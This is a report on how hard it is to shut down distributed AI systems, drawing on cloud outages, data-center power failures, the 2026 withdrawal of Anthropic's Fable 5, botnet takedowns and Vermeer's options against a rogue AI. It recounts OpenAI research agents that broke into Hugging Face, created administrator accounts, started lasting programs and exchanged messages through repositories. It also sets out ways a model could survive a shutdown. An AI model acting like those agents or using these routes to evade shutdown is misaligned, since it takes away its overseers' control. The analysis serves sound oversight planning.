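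Google's design also has a central part, a program that merges the groups' work. Stopping it would end progress on the shared model, but the groups would keep computing. In the published algorithm, each group trains until the central program's step count reaches a target, so without that program the groups could continue indefinitely.

### Running one model across many homes

Machines that are each too small to hold a whole model can also run it together. Petals, an open-source system from 2022, ran a 176-billion-parameter model on volunteers' graphics cards at about one token per second. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, has since used the same approach to generate training data for its SYNTHETIC-2 project. For INTELLECT-2, another project, it coordinated more than 800 machines that produced practice answers for a 32-billion-parameter model.

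Delay is the main obstacle. Each token has to pass through every stage in order before the next one can start. With seven stages and 50 milliseconds between them, a single answer grows by about three tokens a second, however fast the graphics cards are. That would frustrate a person in a conversation, but it could be fast enough for an agent working unattended for days, and the machines can work on many answers at once.

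### Which systems depend on a few large sites

Training the most capable models still requires large data centers. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models overall. Covenant-72B, which followed in March 2026, used a similar amount of computation to those earlier internet-trained models. Big companies may spread a training run over several sites, but these would be few and large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites and expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* treats such company-run projects separately from community training over the internet, which is harder for governments to detect.

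Serving millions of users also takes large sites because it requires many copies of the model, but a smaller site can run a single copy, even of a model as big as Kimi K3. Shutting down the largest data centers could therefore end a mass-market service and stop the training of the model's successor, while thousands of smaller sites could still run the model if they had the weights.

The computation used in internet-based training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs overall. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to do so this decade. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, scored 67 percent on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. That is slightly more than the 66 percent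 scored by Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in July 2023. By that measure, internet training was less than three years behind a leading open model, although Llama 2 did better on several other tests.

Less powerful computers can serve a model with a given ability once a smaller model can do what used to take a larger one. Epoch AI rates the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 as performing about as well as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from around the same time, which needs less than a sixth of the memory. Barnett and colleagues hope that a system for monitoring AI chips could leave out personal computers, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous uses come to need very little computing power. They judge that methods for monitoring or restricting consumer hardware don't yet have even working prototypes.

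## Outages, attacks and failure drills in redundant cloud systems

Cloud companies sometimes lose whole data centers to war, to software faults or in tests run by their own engineers. Each loss roughly shows how much a redundant system can lose and still keep running. None of these losses was meant to halt an AI system, so they are better evidence of what redundancy withstands than of what a deliberate shutdown could achieve.

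### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged equipment there. The attacks damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the firefighting caused further damage, according to the Amazon statement quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

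The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. The third kept operating normally, although some services there were indirectly affected, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, a copy of Amazon's status updates.

Customers who had spread their work over several zones still lost service. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual recovery plans failed because two zones went down together, and that Amazon's computing, storage and database services all had large outages. One likely reason is that many databases keep a copy of the data in each of three zones and accept a change only when two zones confirm it. With two zones down, the third can hold all the data and still be unable to accept changes. An AI model can run without confirmation from other zones, so a cluster in the surviving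 zone with its own copy of the weights could have kept answering requests.

A second Bahrain zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On September 15, Amazon told customers that it could not restore anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and on the region's shared equipment. Amazon also said the destruction in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand, as InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports.

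Customers with data elsewhere did much better. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement that most had re-established operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Careem, a Dubai-based ride-hailing and food-delivery company, went down and then moved its services to other Amazon regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*.

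If losses on this scale hit the running example, with one region losing all three of its clusters and another losing two, 13 of the 18 clusters would still be on, 12 of them in unaffected regions. The weights would survive too. Careem's move also shows that regrowth doesn't depend on automatic software, since determined staff can bring a service back on another continent within a night.

Some customers, however, could not move. Christian points out that government agencies, banks and hospitals are often legally required to keep their data inside the country, so they had to wait for local repairs even though working machines were available abroad. A rule against restarting elsewhere can evidently keep a service down when it could technically be restored, at least if the owner obeys the law.

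### Software faults that reached every copy

Drones have to hit each building separately, but a software fault can reach all of a company's data centers within seconds. In four large outages since 2025, redundancy built to survive the loss of individual machines failed to protect against such faults.

| Outage | Shared part that failed | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy data copied to every region | About 40 minutes until recovery began, up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one region | All regions, more than 60 products |
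| Amazon's US-East-1 region, October 2025 | Software that maintains an address record | 14.5 hours | One region, plus some log-ins and databases elsewhere |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A settings file sent to every machine | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 hours in all | The company's whole network |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | A defect in the gateway servers | About a day | 74 countries and territories |

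Google Cloud checks every request from a customer's software against quotas and policies. Each region runs its own copy of the checking program, Service Control, with its own database. Google had introduced new code for the program one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, so the gradual rollout did not expose the fault. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, on June 12 a policy with blank fields entered the databases, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region because each copy of the program read the same bad data.

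Engineers had built a "red button" to turn off the new code. It was ready about 25 minutes after the crashes began and had taken effect everywhere 15 minutes later. This is one measure of how fast a company can send a stop command around the world when its own staff are in charge and the command concerns one feature. Recovery took longer in the largest region because all the restarting programs called on the same database at once.

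According to BTW Media, Google also reported that the fault did not directly affect infrastructure that customers were already using. An AI model on rented machines could therefore have kept running while the checks on requests failed worldwide. Its operator might have struggled to stop it, because a request to delete a machine also has to pass those checks.

Amazon's outage four months later separated running machines from their controls even more clearly. Customers' programs find DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly draws up a list of addresses, and three others, each in a different zone, apply the newest list. Amazon uses three so the work can continue if one fails.

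On the night of October 19, one of the three programs fell far behind. A second had just applied a newer list and was starting to delete old ones when the slow program overwrote the new list with its outdated one. The second program then deleted that list too, which left the region's address record for DynamoDB empty. None of the three programs could repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand. This collision could not have happened if there had been only one program.

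Machines that customers had started before the fault stayed healthy throughout, but attempts to start new ones failed for most of the next ten hours. The software that manages Amazon's servers holds a lease on each one and must renew it every few minutes. The renewals relied on DynamoDB, so leases expired across the region. When a lease expires, the server keeps running, but the software cannot change the state of any customer's machine on it until it obtains a new lease. An operator who tried to turn off an AI model through Amazon's control plane that night might therefore have been unable to, while the model kept running.

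In contrast, some clusters of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, stayed down because their credentials expired without renewal. Automatic software responded by trying to replace the underlying machines, but no new ones would start. AWS did not restore the last of these clusters until 4:05 the following morning, almost 14 hours after the main outage had ended. This accidental combination kept the clusters down much longer than the original fault did. The credential service in the running example could have a similar effect if clusters stop responding once their keys expire.

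Cloudflare's machines stand between websites and their visitors and block malicious traffic. Every few minutes, the company sends all of these machines an updated file of traits that help distinguish people from automated programs. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions added duplicate entries to the file, which pushed it past the limit of 200 traits and crashed the software that received it. Cloudflare (2025) calls this its worst outage since 2019.

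The database still produced a good file some of the time, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. An older version of the software, still in use for some customers, didn't crash but scored all visitors as likely bots. Running two versions therefore made the fault less harmful but didn't prevent it. ThousandEyes (2025) measured the outage from outside the network and found server errors but no sign of lost network connections. The websites' own servers could have been working normally while the machines in front of them no longer let visitors through. Many customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the log-in page relied on the same failing network.

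In Microsoft's case, failover spread the outage. A July 2026 update to the gateway servers of Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service, contained a defect that froze servers under heavy load, but it did no harm for more than three months. On November 12, nearly 14 percent of gateway capacity was out of service, and traffic from the Teams chat service had shifted to the gateways that handle email. When one server froze, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which had the same defect and froze too. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

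Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back online. Microsoft (2026) concluded that the missing capacity, the shift in Teams traffic and the midday peak in North America would together have been harmless without the defect. Its load tests had missed the problem because they used machines with fewer processor cores. Every server ran the same software, so the backups could all fail in the same way.

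### Why outages make poor off switches

Simple counts of cuts assume independence, and these four cases confirm that this assumption can be badly wrong. A service with thousands of machines may depend on one file or one address record. Someone who needs to stop an AI system may still be unable to use such a weakness.

The company's engineers began working to undo each failure within minutes, and Cloudflare's network even recovered by itself whenever a good file arrived. A shutdown has to last despite anything that would restore the service, and none of these faults would have lasted once the staff found the cause.

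The faults also cut off police departments, schools and governments from Microsoft's tools, along with other users, according to Haranas (2026) in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. A government might accept such disruption if shutting down an AI system would prevent a catastrophe, but probably not if it would only stop invoice fraud.

Outsiders could not have planned around these defects, and the companies have since been removing them. Amazon switched off the faulty address software worldwide until it could be fixed. Google promised to copy policy data gradually and to let requests through when a check fails. These repairs help customers, but each one also removes a point where a single change could stop everything, so shutting down a system may take more cuts after an outage than before.

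The company that runs the service is better placed than an outsider to shut it down, because it still has the channels through which the faults spread. Cloudflare can still reach all its machines within minutes, and after the outage it planned more global kill switches for individual features. Two accidents in 2026 suggest what a deliberate command could do. In February, a Cloudflare clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, a quarter of the total in that service. In July, Microsoft removed network routes by mistake and disrupted its West US cloud region for five hours (Cooter, 2026, *Microsoft's Californian outage*). In both cases, a single error cut many connections at once. But withdrawing addresses and routes only isolates machines, and halting them would have required another command, sent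 by a path that still worked.

### Drills that take a data center out of service

Some companies take data centers out of service on purpose to check that users don't notice. Facebook built a system called Maelstrom for this, which Veeraraghavan and colleagues described in 2018. Services depend on one another, so moving their traffic in the wrong order can break them. Maelstrom stores those dependencies, moves traffic to healthy data centers in a safe order and slows down if the destinations show signs of strain. Engineers tested it by draining real users' traffic from entire data centers and then sending it back. By 2018, Facebook had used Maelstrom for more than four years and in over 100 data center outages.

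Amazon has since offered its customers a smaller drill of the same kind through zonal autoshift, a feature introduced in 2023. Each week, a practice run moves an application's traffic out of one zone for about half an hour. After the 2025 outage, Amazon also began building tests of how its server-management software recovers. That software had stalled during the outage because it had so many leases to set up again that its attempts timed out, and engineers had no established procedure for repairing it.

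A service that passes such drills has spare capacity, which reduces the effect of the first steps of a shutdown. Suppose six equal regions share the traffic and any five can carry all of it. Each region then has room for 20 percent more than its usual load. Removing one region changes nothing for users, and removing two still leaves enough capacity for 80 percent of the traffic. Draining a data center also only redirects its traffic. Its machines stay on with the weights loaded and can take traffic again when the drill ends.

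Drills can also leave out a critical failure. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, wrote in October 2021 that the company's "storm" exercises had taken services, data centers and whole regions offline but had never simulated the loss of the backbone, the private network that connects all its data centers. That month, a command meant to measure the backbone's capacity disconnected all of it, because a bug kept a safety tool from blocking the command. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours.

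Engineers could not reach the equipment remotely and had to travel to the data centers, where strict security slowed them down. Janardhan wrote that power use at individual sites had dropped by tens of megawatts, which suggests that many machines were idle. A single cut had isolated the company's entire service and also locked out the people with authority over the machines. A team that isolates an AI system before halting it could lock itself out in the same way.

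### Data centers that lost the grid and kept running

Cutting the electricity to a large data center may not shut it down, because large data centers have batteries and generators for that event. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid. Data centers in Virginia have disconnected from the grid together at least three times since 2024.

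In July 2024, a high-voltage line failed and about 70 data centers disconnected from the grid. In February 2025, another line malfunctioned and roughly 40 data centers switched to backup power at the same moment, according to a news report reproduced by MishTalk. Those 40 had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes. The utility did not order these disconnections. Sensors at each site detect a grid disturbance and disconnect the building to protect its equipment (PJ Media, 2026).

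Mike Bryson, a senior executive at the regional grid operator PJM, said after the first two events that he worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. In July 2026, a group of facilities in Northern Virginia switched to backup power, which removed about 3 percent of PJM's demand, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. A newsletter by the design company ZURB said demand fell by 3,100 megawatts within about 30 seconds. Voltage disturbances extended as far as Chicago.

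A data center that leaves the grid can keep computing, so cutting its grid supply may not stop an AI system there until the fuel runs out, even if the legal obstacles to ordering the cut are overcome. How long that takes depends as much on fuel deliveries as on the tanks. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one off-grid data center in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July 2026. Disconnecting many large sites at once could also destabilize the grid for other users.

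Backup power can fail. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main supply to one of the three zones in Google's London region. Google blamed the delay in restoring power on the settings of an industrial controller. Haranas reports that banks, courts and hospitals had problems for about six hours. A shutdown plan can't rely on such failures because they are much too rare, even though they happen often enough to trouble cloud companies.

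Firefighters carried out the most complete shutdown of a building in any of these episodes. According to an Amazon statement to customers, quoted by 404 Media, the fire department shut off both the outside supply and the generators at the first UAE site to catch fire in March 2026, and the company had to wait for permission to restore power. But this was one building, and its owner wanted the firefighters' help. Shutting down an AI service with 18 clusters could require 18 such teams.

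### A national blackout

A government can also disconnect a whole country. At the end of September 2025, Afghanistan's Taliban authorities shut down internet service nationwide, and NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, measured connectivity at about 1 percent of its normal level. Service began to return after about two days. This is close to the best case for isolating a country by decree, because the authorities could order the remaining companies to comply, had few international links to cut and were willing to disrupt banks, flights and telephone calls.

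Even so, the last 1 percent of traffic can include a great deal of text. Suppose a country normally exchanges 100 gigabits a second with the outside world and 1 percent of that still gets through. If each answer takes 200 bytes a second, the remaining gigabit a second could carry a model's answers to more than 600,000 people at once. Most users would be cut off, but anyone with a surviving connection could keep using the model almost as before.

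People inside the country could also keep using a model in a local data center, if the authorities had left the internal network running.

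## Deliberate shutdowns of AI services and botnets

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew two AI models from all users under a US government order. This withdrawal is probably the closest anyone has come to a full-scale test of stopping a widely distributed AI service. A month later, the AI platform Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by AI agents without knowing who was running them. Police and security companies have much longer experience with botnets, whose operators try to undo every shutdown.

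### One order and many machines

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations working on cyberdefense. Customers could use Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps and programming tools, the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Amazon sold access in two ways (AWS, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the model reached hundreds of millions of people.

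The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the day through accounts from people on both sides. The programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which borrows Anthropic's title, records when the model stopped answering a script that greeted it about once a minute. The following timeline combines these accounts with a copy of Amazon's status notice that Pingoru published.

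| US Eastern time, June 12 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| 1:00 p.m. | By phone, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out, with Fable 5 still available |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
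| 9:58 p.m. | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's server refuses the next request |

Only one unnamed source at Anthropic reported the 90-minute deadline, which came before any legal order and passed without effect. Once the written order arrived, the withdrawal took four hours and 38 minutes, measured by Willison's account. Amazon's notice and the refusal of his request were only 33 minutes apart, so the technical work may have taken less than an hour. Much of the remaining time was probably spent on argument and legal advice, since Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still making the company's case to officials after hearing that the order was coming.

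The order barred only foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and no way to shut off access more selectively, so it cut off everyone.

Very few parties had to act. Anthropic rejected requests to its own service and asked Amazon to do the same. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot that day, and access through Google and Microsoft ended too. If the three cloud companies in the running example also sold access directly, ending access would take four cuts, one by the operator and one by each cloud company, instead of 18 at the clusters. One company's authority over who may use a model can therefore matter far more than the number of machines running it.

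### Withdrawn but not halted

The withdrawal cut users off from the two models without requiring anyone to switch off a machine or delete a file. The server that rejected Willison's request was still running, since it returned a reply recommending Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that stayed available throughout. At least one copy of Fable 5 probably kept running too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that government researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones that Anthropic developed during the suspension, and testing them properly would require a working model.

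Nothing resisted the order either. Anthropic disagreed with it publicly but obeyed. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another matter. But it had also just filed for a stock market listing, after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and had a great deal to lose by defying the government. Someone running stolen weights in secret would not face that pressure.

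A shutdown may miss indirect routes to the withdrawn model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised customers to check whether any alternative model name, fallback setting or secondary platform still led to Fable 5. Nobody has reported finding such a route, but the advice suggests that a customer may have many connections to trace after only three days of use.

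The order may also have removed less capability than it seemed to. Anthropic later tested several other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, from the company behind Kimi K3. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, people who wanted help with that exploit could have got it elsewhere the same evening.

The models came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, a little under three weeks after it went down, and to the cloud platforms soon afterwards. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Perez points out that current rules on stopping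 AI barely address this kind of conditional reopening.

Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた*, a test by a Japanese company that resells Claude, found the restored Fable 5 listed in five Amazon regions, up from two before the suspension. The model had stayed down because Anthropic and its partners chose to comply with the order, and once the order ended they could restore it wherever they had machines.

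### An intrusion with no known source

Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, had no such authority to call on in July 2026. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts had flagged an intrusion into the company's systems. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were, and it had to stop them with only what it controlled.

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Tom's Hardware. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last recorded action to July 13 at 14:14 UTC, after the security team had cut network access. The team also closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed passwords and keys. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security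 incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on their own servers and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. A response team that relies on another company's model could lose access to it during an emergency.

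On July 16, Hugging Face published its disclosure and said it had reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on July 19 connected with an internal test of OpenAI's models' hacking skills. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, and they identified OpenAI as the source only when they shared their findings.

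The tracing took seven days from the end of the intrusion, or four from the public disclosure. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI named itself on July 21. OpenAI kept running the test that led to the intrusion until the alert on July 19. Hugging Face had isolated its systems from the agents, but only OpenAI, which did not yet know it needed to act, could halt them.

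OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The technical report concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### A leftover copy inside one company

The halt took more than a week, although it should have been about as easy as such a task can be. OpenAI owned the accounts, ran the research environment and had outside experts to help. In the first hours of July 20, responders ended six groups of programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages. The responders also stopped the test and later blocked it from running at all.

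By July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the research models involved, and they had locked down the weights. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, staff shut down another version from the same family, which they had overlooked because it received little traffic.

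That leftover version is the clearest real example so far of the missing nineteenth cluster. It stayed available for six days after the reported shutdown, even though the company was looking for it. There is no sign that it did any harm. But a planner who assumes a 5 percent chance of an incomplete inventory may be too optimistic, at least for research environments, where staff constantly create and copy new versions of models.

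Perez notes that neither the June withdrawal nor Hugging Face's defense relied on a law written for stopping AI. Anthropic acted under an export-control order, and Hugging Face used its own security measures. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, is meant to provide such a law.

### Botnets that take orders from a few servers

Botnet operators do resist shutdown. They need a way to send commands to infected machines whose owners don't know about the infection. In the simplest design, every infected machine contacts a small number of command servers. Defenders can take over those servers, or the domain names that lead to them, so that the machines stop receiving commands from the operator. Defenders often redirect the machines to a server they control, known as a sinkhole, where they can count the infections.

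Emotet, a botnet whose operators were paid by other criminals to install programs on people's computers, had a central design of this kind. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over several hundred of its servers. The US Justice Department put the number of infected computers at more than 1.6 million, so the police had to take over only about one server for every few thousand infected computers. Unlike in most takedowns, they also removed the malware. German police used the captured servers to send out a program that deleted Emotet from the infected computers on April 25.

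Emotet was back by mid-November, less than ten months after the takedown. The police had cleaned up the running copies, but people who still had the code spread a new version through TrickBot, another botnet that was still operating. By March 2022, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries. Similarly, if a shutdown stopped every running copy of an AI model but missed one file of weights, someone could use that file to start the model again.

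Conficker, a worm that began to spread in November 2008, forced defenders to block new domain names every day. Infected machines used the date to calculate a list of them and checked those domains for instructions, so the operators needed to register only one. Security companies, domain registries and ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, formed a working group to register or block the names first. Early versions used 250 names a day. In March 2009 the operators released a version that generated 50,000 a day, of which each machine tried 500.

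At that rate, the working group had to deal with about 18 million names a year. If it missed a single name, each machine had a 1 percent chance of finding that name that day, so in a botnet of five million machines, the operators could have reached about 50,000. The operators could also send updates directly from machine to machine, as they did in April 2009, and blocking domain names could not have prevented this.

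The working group still kept the botnet from being much use to its operators, who eventually abandoned it. In 2015, six years after defenders had cut off the commands, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected. National clean-up centers had made no visible difference. The Conficker operation had largely succeeded in isolating the botnet but had not fully halted it.

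Recent operations have been larger and better coordinated.

| Date | Target | Who acted | What they cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lumma, a password-stealing service | Microsoft, with US, European and Japanese authorities | About 2,300 domain names |
| May 2025 | Danabot and several other malware networks | Police in Europe and North America | About 300 servers and 650 domain names in four days |
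| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and the Elysium botnet | Police in Europe, North America and Australia | 1,025 servers and 20 domain names in four days |
| March 2026 | Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, with over three million infected devices | US, Canadian and German authorities | Command servers and domain names |

These shutdowns were fast and large, but they were not permanent. The security company Trend Micro reported that Lumma's activity was back near its usual level within about two months. Another company, Zscaler, found a new version of Danabot in November 2025, six months after the police action. Operators can also adapt after incomplete shutdowns. According to the Chinese research group XLab, Kimwolf's operators began publishing its server addresses through a blockchain naming system in December 2025, after unknown parties had disabled its domain names at least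 three times. Domain registrars cannot remove entries from that system.

### Peer-to-peer botnets

In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass commands to one another, so defenders have no central server to seize. In *P2PWNED* (2013), Christian Rossow, Dennis Andriesse and colleagues studied all eleven such botnets then active. They counted the infected machines using crawlers and sensors. A crawler asked each reachable machine for a list of its neighbors, then asked those neighbors for theirs, and so on. A sensor joined the botnet and waited for other machines to contact it.

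Most infected computers were behind home routers or firewalls that block incoming connections, so the crawlers could not contact them. The sensors found machines that the crawlers had missed this way. Some of the botnets had more than a million members. Someone who planned a shutdown from the reachable machines alone would have had a list that left out most of the botnet.

Rossow and colleagues also tested ways of disrupting the botnets. The usual method is to fill the machines' neighbor lists with the defenders' addresses. They found Kelihos and ZeroAccess vulnerable to this, but Sality and the peer-to-peer version of Zeus were highly resistant. Zeus limited how many neighbors a machine would accept from one range of addresses. Sality gave priority to neighbors that had been reliable, so newly planted machines gained little influence.

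That version of Zeus, known as Gameover Zeus, had between 500,000 and a million infected machines when the FBI and its partners attacked it at the end of May 2014. Earlier attempts by researchers had failed. This time, with help from some of Rossow's coauthors, the team attacked every channel over one weekend. They replaced the infected machines' neighbor lists, police seized important servers, and a US court ordered the botnet's backup domain names blocked. The operators could have used any channel left open to repair the others.

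Six weeks later, the Justice Department reported that all or nearly all of the active machines were communicating only with the government's substitute server. The number of infected machines had fallen by just 31 percent. In July, criminals began spreading a new version without the peer-to-peer network, but they had to start infecting machines again from scratch and never rebuilt the botnet to its old size.

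A botnet run from central servers is easier to shut down, but its operator can often rent new servers and start again. Breaking up a peer-to-peer botnet takes much more preparation, because defenders have to understand how its machines choose their neighbors. Once defenders succeed, the operator may have more trouble regaining control, because the machines no longer have a route back to him. Gameover Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet, stayed down longer than several centrally controlled ones, although one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

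### Where the likeness to AI systems ends

Defenders usually consider a botnet stopped when its operator can no longer send commands. An infected machine without orders may do little, which is why a million leftover copies of Conficker caused no catastrophe. An AI agent might keep carrying out its last instructions as long as its model and tools work, in which case cutting off the operator's commands would be much less effective than it is against a botnet.

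The comparison is less worrying because a large AI model needs far more hardware than a botnet program, which is small enough to run unnoticed on an old computer, a camera or a television box. The three million devices in the March 2026 operation could not have run a copy of Kimi K3, though they could have relayed messages for one running elsewhere.

Even a botnet of gaming computers would struggle to run Kimi K3, because the model's weights would have to be split across at least 188 graphics cards with eight gigabytes of memory each. If each token passed through the machines one after another, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between them, each token would take more than nine seconds and an answer of 1,000 tokens would take over two and a half hours. If each machine were available 99 percent of the time, all 188 would be available together only 15 percent of the time. Spare machines for every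 part of the model would help, but the botnet would have to be several times larger.

Someone who wanted to run a large model secretly would probably look for servers rather than home computers. Servers are expensive, and their owners are likely to notice if someone else is using them. Defenders would then need the cooperation of perhaps hundreds of companies, which is far more realistic than persuading a million households to remove malware from their computers.

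This protection is much weaker against small models, because each infected gaming computer could run a complete copy without contacting any other. Defenders might cut off the botnet's operator within a weekend, as they did with Gameover Zeus, and still depend on the computers' owners to stop the copies.

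## Expert assessments, exercises and proposed shutdown laws

Nobody has had to stop a dangerous AI system running on thousands of unknown machines, and a realistic rehearsal would do enormous damage. Analysts have instead worked out what each shutdown method would need to succeed, run simulated crises with officials, and searched the records of smaller incidents. They are pessimistic about what a government could do alone at the last minute, but more hopeful about shutting down systems in known data centers if companies and authorities prepare.

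### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) studied three ways to fight an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI programs. He chose them because the United States, acting alone, could conceivably use each one quickly and worldwide. For each option, he listed the assumptions it depends on and used published engineering studies to judge how plausible they were.

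A nuclear explosion high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimeter antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centers may offer similar protection. One explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometers to more than three quarters of the full strength, so covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 explosions.

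Vermeer sees no practical way to find out beforehand how much equipment would fail. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war, and the pulses would cripple power grids and computers that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. He thinks authorities who knew where the AI was running would do better to cut the power there.

Shutting down the internet could slow an AI's spread and keep its copies from coordinating. One method is to make the largest backbone networks withdraw the routes they announce, but most of these networks probably belong to companies outside the United States. Another is to shut down the root servers of DNS, the internet's address book. Nine of the twelve organizations that run them are headquartered in the United States, so Vermeer considers this option more tractable. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so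 most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead of names.

The third method, physically disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables, would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Disconnecting the busiest sites could disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would still link many places, with more than enough capacity for the text an AI would send. Even a successful internet shutdown would only isolate the copies of the AI. Responders would still have to find and halt them, and would have to coordinate without the internet.

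The last option is to release AI programs against the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another kind would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. He rates these programs as relatively more likely to work than the other options, though highly speculative. A program with enough freedom to beat the rogue AI might also escape its owners' control. However, its owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to use whatever machines it could find. The vermin would also be a distributed system that someone would eventually have to shut down. A built-in kill switch would help, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it first.

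Vermeer deliberately left out cutting power to particular data centers and any plan that starts with lengthy talks between countries. His doubts therefore don't extend to a coordinated shutdown of known sites. He recommends planning with partners in advance, so that they could act quickly in their own regions and do less damage than a global measure would.

### An exercise with an unknown attacker

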